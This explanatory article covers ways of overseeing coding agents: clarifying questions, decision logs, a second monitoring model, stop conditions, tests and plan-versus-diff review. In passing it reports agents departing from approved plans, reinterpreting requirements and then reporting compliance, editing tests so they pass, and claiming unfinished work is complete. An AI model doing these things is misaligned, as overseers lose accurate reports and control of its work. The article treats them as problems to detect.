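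With an ordinary plan, the fictional programmer Nikos overlooked the choice of single-blind review. In Aporia, he gets the question "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" This reminds him that he also wants the authors' names hidden from reviewers, so he answers yes and adds that requirement as a comment. For the password reset, the bank might contain the entry "A reset ends every open session: yes". Its test would log in from two browsers, reset the password in one and check that the other has to log in again.

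The 14 programmers in the study made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and about 13.5 times as many in answer to questions. Nine said Aporia raised points they hadn't thought of. One estimated that without the questions they would "miss at least 5" of their decisions.

Participants also knew their software better after using Aporia. Of the rules they described, 4.7% didn't match the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. They left out an average of 1.7 rules with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, although that difference could be due to chance. Seven participants began to doubt their design while answering the survey about their Claude Code task, and none did after using Aporia.

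The study doesn't show which part of Aporia made the difference. Participants rated the decision bank highest (4.4 out of 5) and the tests lowest (3.3), and 11 of the 14 said they didn't always look at the tests. But the agent ran the tests anyway, so they may have removed some mismatches without anyone reading them. The researchers also measured whether people knew what their software did, which doesn't show whether they had chosen well.

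Aporia records only decisions that a test can check. That suits the six behaviour rules of plan C, but it would probably leave out the choice of mail library.

Aporia's questions don't build on each other in a fixed order, and some participants were unsure how their decisions were related or when they had made enough of them. In *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system for developing operating systems with agents, the agent instead works in a loop. It analyses the code, asks the developer a few focused questions, and uses each answer to analyse the code again, which may raise new questions. The loop ends when the agent and the developer agree on the intended behaviour, the limits of the task and the constraints of the existing system.

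For the password reset, the first round might establish that a reset ends every session. The agent would then look at how sessions work, find that the mobile app uses separate login tokens that last a year, and ask whether the reset should cancel those too. A single list of questions would probably miss that question. On 11 bug fixes in the Linux kernel, the whole system was 1.8 times as accurate as Codex, but that figure doesn't measure the question loop's contribution.

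### Interruptions, quick answers and missing questions

Several of Aporia's design choices were meant to limit how much its questions interrupt people. In early trials, too many questions at once overwhelmed people, while too few left them waiting. Open-ended questions took too much effort to answer, so the researchers switched to yes-or-no questions. In the main study, participants rated the two tools as about equally demanding, but four of them found some questions irrelevant, too detailed or too obvious. Many said they would use a tool like Aporia for critical work or when they weren't sure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits. This agrees with the formula, because skipping questions on a small edit with a clear goal risks little.

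People may also answer without thinking. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. The outcome then depends on the wording. A reflexive yes logs an intruder out if the agent asks "Should a reset end every open session?" but leaves them logged in if it asks "Should users stay logged in after a reset?" Recommended options carry the same risk because a user can accept all of them, as the researcher at Datadog Security Labs did on purpose. Kasibatla and colleagues suggest letting people choose from a list of alternatives. Leaving out the recommendation for the two or three most consequential choices might also help, though none of these studies tested that.

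Following a suggestion isn't always careless. One Aporia participant would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it after seeing that the existing code had one.

The hardest problem is that agents can't ask about what they haven't noticed, and a long list of good questions can make a plan look complete when it isn't. Kasibatla and colleagues treat this as unsolved. In Aporia, the programmer can add decisions, but only those they think of. Ji and colleagues found that a model can ask more in one tool than in another without becoming safer, so asking more often doesn't necessarily help. Building the feature twice would reveal only some of the choices the agent never raised.

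### Do questions lead people to the wrong subject?

Kellogg's remark that people who plan with an agent get stuck on technologies is part of a more basic objection to plan mode. In job interviews, he gave candidates a task such as building an app for searching meeting notes and let them use any AI tools. The more time they spent planning, the longer and more complex the implementation became, a correlation he calls "almost perfect".

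Kellogg's explanation, which he says may be wrong, is that the person and the agent push each other towards complicated solutions. The agent suggests several services, databases and encryption, and the person agrees because these sound professional and the agent will do the work. The agent also doesn't know which problems are realistic, so it plans for all of them. Kellogg compares it to a brilliant engineer in an unfamiliar field, who builds something far too complex because they don't yet know what they can leave out.

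Kellogg's observation is weak evidence that planning causes complexity. Kellogg gives no measurements, and candidates with more ambitious ideas would both plan longer and build more. People in a job interview also have a reason to show off their technical knowledge. But Kellogg's point about subject matter fits Datadog Security Labs' experiment, where the agents raised technology choices and never asked who may read a document.

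This argument applies more to the questions agents usually ask than to asking questions at all. Kellogg says the problem isn't inherent to plan mode, and he recommends explaining the domain to the agent, including who will use the software, what is unusual about the organisation and which parts tend to break first. Aporia's questions avoid much of the problem because they concern only what the software does. A developer can get a similar effect in plan mode by telling the agent to ask about users, data and failures, and to follow the existing code when choosing libraries.

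An agent that has never heard of a gigabyte-sized health record won't ask a yes/no question about one. A very general question such as "Can you provide more details?" isn't much better, since Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that it is easy to answer but gives little guidance. Something in between might work, such as first asking what a new colleague would get wrong about these users or their data. For the password reset, a support manager could reply that many customers get their email an hour late, and the agent would then have reason to question the 30-minute link.

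## Finding the choices made after approval

Suppose the person approves plan C for the password reset, with its 30-minute link and an added line about using the existing mail library. Partway through the work, the agent opens the mail settings and finds that the library sends queued emails once an hour. If people request links evenly over the hour, about half of the links will expire before the email goes out. Nobody raised this before approval because nobody had read that settings file. The agent now has to decide how to handle the problem, and the person needs a way to find out what it decided.

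### Departing from the plan and filling a gap

If the agent makes the link work for 60 minutes, it departs from plan C, in which the person approved 30. Plan B has no rule about link lifetime, so the same line of code fills a gap in the plan without breaking a rule.

| What the approved plan contains | What the code does | What happened | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A reset link works for 30 minutes" | Links work for 60 minutes | Departure | Restore the 30 minutes, or change the plan and approve it again |
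| No rule on link lifetime | Links work for 60 minutes | The agent filled a gap | Decide the lifetime for the first time |
| "Links expire after a suitable time" | Links work for 60 minutes | The agent filled a gap that the plan seems to cover | Decide the lifetime and replace the vague rule |
| No rule on link lifetime | Links never expire | The gap stayed open | Notice that a decision is missing |

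Departures from the plan are easier to find than gaps the agent filled, because the reviewer can compare the code with a specific sentence in the plan. If an agent keeps filling gaps, its plans probably cover too little, but longer plans won't help if it keeps departing from them. The two can be hard to tell apart when an agent reinterprets a requirement to suit its own solution, as in Wang and Zhang's experiments, because the agent may then report that it followed the plan.

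Extra work is another borderline case. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes each, then analysed 102 Reddit threads about supervising agents. One developer on Reddit treated anything outside the plan as a problem, "even if the extra thing looks reasonable on its own". Another defined "done" before the work started as one passing test and no changes outside one file. A rule like this turns a gap into a departure, because an edit the plan never mentioned now breaks the rule. If the rule covered every choice missing from the plan, the agent couldn't even name a function, so it works best for a few kinds of change.

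### A log the agent keeps

A decision log is a running record of the choices the agent made while working. It can also show the other options the agent had, if the agent writes them down. An action log, which the harness can record automatically, lists only the commands and edits.

For the password reset, a short log might look like this:

| | What the agent chose | Reason and alternative | What the plan contains |
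|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new table for the hashed reset tokens | Keeps short-lived data apart; extra columns in the users table would also work | Hashes only, no table layout |
| 2 | The count of link requests goes in the database | A count in memory would start again whenever the server restarts | Three links an hour, but no place for the count |
| 3 | New passwords need at least 12 characters | The sign-up page has the same rule | Nothing |
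| 4 | Links work for 60 minutes | Emails go out once an hour, so half the links would expire first | 30 minutes |

The agent should have asked the person about entry 4. It found a real problem and gave an honest reason, but its solution isn't very good. With hourly emails and 60-minute links, a quarter of users would have 15 minutes or less to use the link, even if the email arrived the moment it was sent. The person might have preferred to send reset emails immediately and keep the 30-minute links. The last column shows the conflict, but it also helps to put any entry that contradicts the plan at the top, since a reader who skims will otherwise see the table layout first.

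*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did. The developers were also asked what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. About a third of the answers involved seeing what the agent does and why, and one respondent asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log".

A log the agent writes itself can include only choices the agent recognised as choices. For example, if the agent ended every browser session after a reset but never looked at the mobile app, where users stay logged in separately, the log would have no entry about the app.

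### How much an agent's own report leaves out

Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, measured a similar weakness in data analysis. Their material was 204 analyses that agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written independently, all on the same data and the same question, whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Each agent had produced a script and a written report. The researchers added 19 analyses by human teams, and a language model processed them all:

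1. It divided each script so that every line belonged either to a decision, such as how to treat missing skin-tone ratings, or to a category like loading files or drawing charts.
2. It divided each report into claims.
3. It matched the decisions in the code to the claims.

About 7% to 9% of decisions matched no claim and were counted as "silent decisions". The model also tried to recover the decisions from the reports alone, and found about 64% of them in the agents' reports and 53% in the human teams' reports. When a report mentioned a decision, it agreed with the code 92.1% of the time for agents and 84.7% for human teams.

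Vague wording probably explains the gap between the 7% to 9% and the 36% that the model couldn't recover. A report may mention that the analysis adjusts for player characteristics, which is enough to match the claim to the code but not to reconstruct which characteristics. The analyses contained about 18 decisions each, so a typical agent's report would omit one or two entirely and leave about six that a reader couldn't reconstruct. For a password reset, "added rate limiting" would be similarly vague.

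The 7% to 9% figure is uncertain. A Claude Opus model did the matching, and in one comparison the rate roughly doubled when a Sonnet model did it instead. Balaji and colleagues haven't established which rate is more accurate. The study also covers only one dataset and one agent model. Its reports were ordinary write-ups of an analysis, so an agent told to log each choice as it goes might well leave out less.

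The study also gives a reason not to organise a log under fixed headings. Earlier researchers had tried to sort the decisions in the same agent analyses into 21 categories, but a third of the 1,120 items they extracted did not fit any category. An agent using a log template with headings for database, libraries and security would have no obvious place to record a change to the link lifetime.

A team can have the finished code read independently instead of trusting the log. In ForkSCOPE, extracting the decisions cost about $1.91 per analysis, so a team could afford to do it for any change that matters. The resulting list is still incomplete. When the researchers ran the extraction twice on the same scripts, the two sets of decisions overlapped well but not fully, with agreement between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on how strictly they compared them. Because the method starts from lines of code,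 it also can't find decisions to leave something out, such as a mobile app that nobody wrote code for.

### A second model that reads along

A reviewer who finds a choice in a finished log or script learns about it late. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tried to show people the agent's choices while it was still working. They had interviewed 12 daily users of agents, 10 of whom often watched the agent to catch wrong assumptions. Most found its running record of reasoning unreadable, and one without a technical background had given up and said, "I basically trust it."

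SIDECAR is a chat panel next to the main agent's chat. A small, fast model reads the conversation, the agent's reasoning and the code as they arrive, and lists choices that the user's prompt didn't specify. For example, it might list the formula the agent picked for how many dishes a party needs. Each item links to the passage it came from, and the model lists nothing until it has a minimum amount of evidence. SIDECAR also suggests directions to explore, such as handling allergies. It can't change the agent's work unless the user moves a message into the main chat and sends it.

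Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two 15-minute tasks, one with SIDECAR and one without. Half of them built small web tools and half made short videos, all from deliberately vague task descriptions. SIDECAR showed them 54 decisions and 58 suggestions in total, and they opened 45 of the 112 to read more.

Several participants found gaps in their prompts. One said the list revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". Six noticed an unwanted choice while the agent was still working. One of them saw what kind of game the agent was making, realised they wanted something else and stepped in. Without SIDECAR, the same participant had understood what the agent was doing only when the finished screen appeared.

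Other items were irrelevant to the person reading them. For one designer with no coding background, the list included several real gaps in an algorithm the agent had written for her sign-up tool. She had deliberately left the algorithm to the agent and wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font. A developer might have had the opposite reaction, so each person has to specify which kinds of choices they want to make. In the video tasks, one suggestion about fixing camera movement appeared before the participant had seen any video. People also struggled when new items arrived faster than they could consider them, and one described having to make small and big decisions at the same time.

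The extra involvement took mental effort, with the median rating for mental demand rising from 2.5 without SIDECAR to 5.0 with it on a seven-point scale. Many participants also paid more attention to the panel than to the code in the main chat, so they could overlook something important if the panel missed it. Pu and colleagues didn't check how many of the agent's choices SIDECAR found, whether it described them correctly, or whether the finished work was better. The study also can't separate the effect of the decision list from that of the chat, and five participants said they were engaged partly because of novelty.

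### Conditions that send the agent back

Instead of relying on the person to spot a choice, a plan can list the changes for which the agent must stop and ask again. Three are easy to define, and a script can detect most cases of them:

| Condition | How a script can detect it | Example in the password reset | What gets past the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dependency | A new line in the file that lists the project's libraries | The agent adds a second mail library | Code copied from a library into the project |
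| Changed data format | A new script that alters the database, or a change to the format of a reply | The agent adds a column to the users table | An existing column that now holds seconds instead of minutes |
| Wider scope | An edit outside a list of allowed files | The agent rewrites the login page | An unrequested feature inside an allowed file |

The script should run automatically. Several harnesses support hooks, which are small programs that run at set moments, such as after each edit. A developer in Park and colleagues' Reddit sample pointed out that an agent can give written guidance less weight as the conversation grows, whereas "a hook is code; it fires every time". Another developer had connected two agents so they could exchange messages, and made the connection freeze and alert the developer if anything unusual happened.

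None of these checks would have caught entry 4. Changing 30 to 60 in an allowed file adds no library, alters no data format and stays within scope. So the plan also needs a condition that only the agent can apply, which is to stop and ask whenever it is about to do something the plan rules out. The agent should name the conflict and the options, for example: "The plan has 30-minute links, but emails go out once an hour. Should I send reset emails immediately, or make the links last longer?"

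Developers seem to want stops of this kind. In the survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous. They mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they requested (51%), and only 34% because of a risky command. Those who had stepped in over unrequested changes were more likely to want a check-in when the agent left the original plan (59% against 34%). These are memories and preferences, so they don't show that such stops improve the software.

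Too many conditions for stopping defeat their purpose, because developers may approve the agent's requests without looking closely. In the survey, 64% of developers often did this for at least one type of agent action, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. With the earlier figures of 15 minutes for an interruption and 120 minutes to repair a wrong consequential choice, stopping saves time on average if the agent's own choice would be wrong more than one time in eight (15 ÷ 120). It never saves time for a function name that takes 3 minutes to fix, because the interruption takes longer than the fix.

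The right list may also change as agents improve. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied the writings of four prominent developers who adopted coding agents early, in 2025. All four kept decisions about architecture, technology and system boundaries for themselves. The researchers' 2026 survey found that humans were still accountable, but agents were much more involved in the work. A team that copied the four developers' rules today might stop its agents too often.

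If each developer writes their own list, two people on one team could apply very different conditions to the same kind of change. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy agents got, while differences between activities such as testing and security work explained 2.1%. This is a good reason for a team to agree on the conditions together.

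### Acceptance criteria as tests

A test catches entry 4 whether or not the agent mentions it. The criterion of waiting 31 minutes and expecting an error can be written as a test that simulates the wait, so it runs in a fraction of a second. If links expire after 60 minutes, the test fails and the agent has to deal with the conflict.

That criterion alone is too weak, since a link that stopped working after one minute would pass. A second test should open a link after 29 minutes and expect it to work. Each rule in plan C needs a similar pair of tests, one for what must happen and one for what must not. For the request limit, the third request in an hour should produce an email and the fourth shouldn't.

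The agent can also make a failing test pass by changing the test. One of the Reddit developers watched for this and wanted to make sure the agent didn't "make up criteria or change criteria as it goes". A team can guard against it by leaving the files that test the plan's rules off the list of files the agent may edit, so that any edit to them sends the agent back for approval. It also helps if a person, or at least a different agent, writes these tests before the coding starts, so that the same misreading doesn't end up in both the code and the tests.

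Tests, including Aporia's, check only what somebody has already decided. One of the 19 developers whom Park and colleagues observed first checked the tests for his acceptance criteria, then used the feature, clicking around to see what would break. Using the feature can expose gaps such as a phone that is still logged in after the reset, but it won't expose an unhashed reset token.

### Comparing the finished change with the plan

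A reviewer can compare the plan and the diff in both directions. Starting from the plan, they look for the code that implements each rule, which takes seven searches for plan C with the mail library line. This finds rules the agent skipped or changed, including the 60-minute link. It also helps check the agent's closing message, since 41% of the developers surveyed often saw agents claim work was complete when parts were missing or broken.

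They start from the diff and look for the part of the plan that each change belongs to. This reveals additions, such as a page where administrators can see who has requested a reset, and gaps the agent filled, such as the 12-character minimum. Most of these will be fine, but the reviewer is considering them for the first time. One of the developers Park and colleagues observed saw this as the purpose of review. He said that a plan can't capture everything he wants, the agent guesses some of the rest, and the guesses become visible only at this stage.

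Checking in either direction misses anything absent from both texts, such as the forgotten mobile app, so the reviewer still has to try the feature out.

The comparison is harder for large changes. In the survey, 55% of developers found it difficult to review changes that were large or spread across many files, and 69% agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with what agents produce. Some developers on Reddit gave part of the review to other agents. One ran separate passes for security, missing tests and overcomplicated code, because a single review of everything tended to yield generic advice. Another used models from different providers, hoping they would miss different problems. An agent given the plan and the diff can do both comparisons reasonably cheaply, but a person still has to judge the gaps it finds.

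The practitioners studied by Agarwal and colleagues described checking code against the spec mainly when a change was complete, and much less afterward. A later task could raise the link lifetime from 30 to 60 minutes without anyone looking at the old plan. The two tests would still catch that, so they are worth keeping after the plan is gone.

### What a match rate can measure

Anthropic's training course proposes tracking how often the merged change, meaning the version that the team accepts into its main code, still matches the approved plan:

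match rate = merged changes that match their plan ÷ merged changes that had a plan

Comparing the plan with the finished code can reveal departures from the plan. If the match rate falls from 90% to 60% after a team switches to another model, the new model may be following plans less closely. But a low rate can have other causes, such as plans written before anyone had read the code. Some departures are also improvements, and if a team treats every mismatch as a failure, people have a reason to keep a bad plan or to rewrite it afterwards to fit the code.

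The rate doesn't measure gaps, because a plan with few rules is easy to match. Suppose two teams each build 20 features like the password reset, with seven consequential decisions per feature, or 140 in all. One team approves one-line requests like plan A. The other approves plans like plan C, and the agent departs from one rule in each of three features.

| | One-line requests | Plans like plan C |
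|---|---|---|
| Changes that match their plan | 20 of 20 (100%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Consequential decisions settled before approval | 0 of 140 | 120 of 140 |
| Consequential decisions built as approved | 0 of 140 | 117 of 140 (84%) |

The team with the perfect match rate approved none of its consequential decisions. The last row gives a better picture, but like coverage it can only be estimated for real features. An easier measure to add is the number of consequential choices found after approval, in logs, tests or review, that the plan had no rule for. This count will miss some choices, and it will rise when a team looks harder, so it can't be used to rank teams. It mainly shows what kind of decision keeps turning up. If three features in a row reach review without a rule about who may see the data, the team knows to ask about that before approving the next plan.
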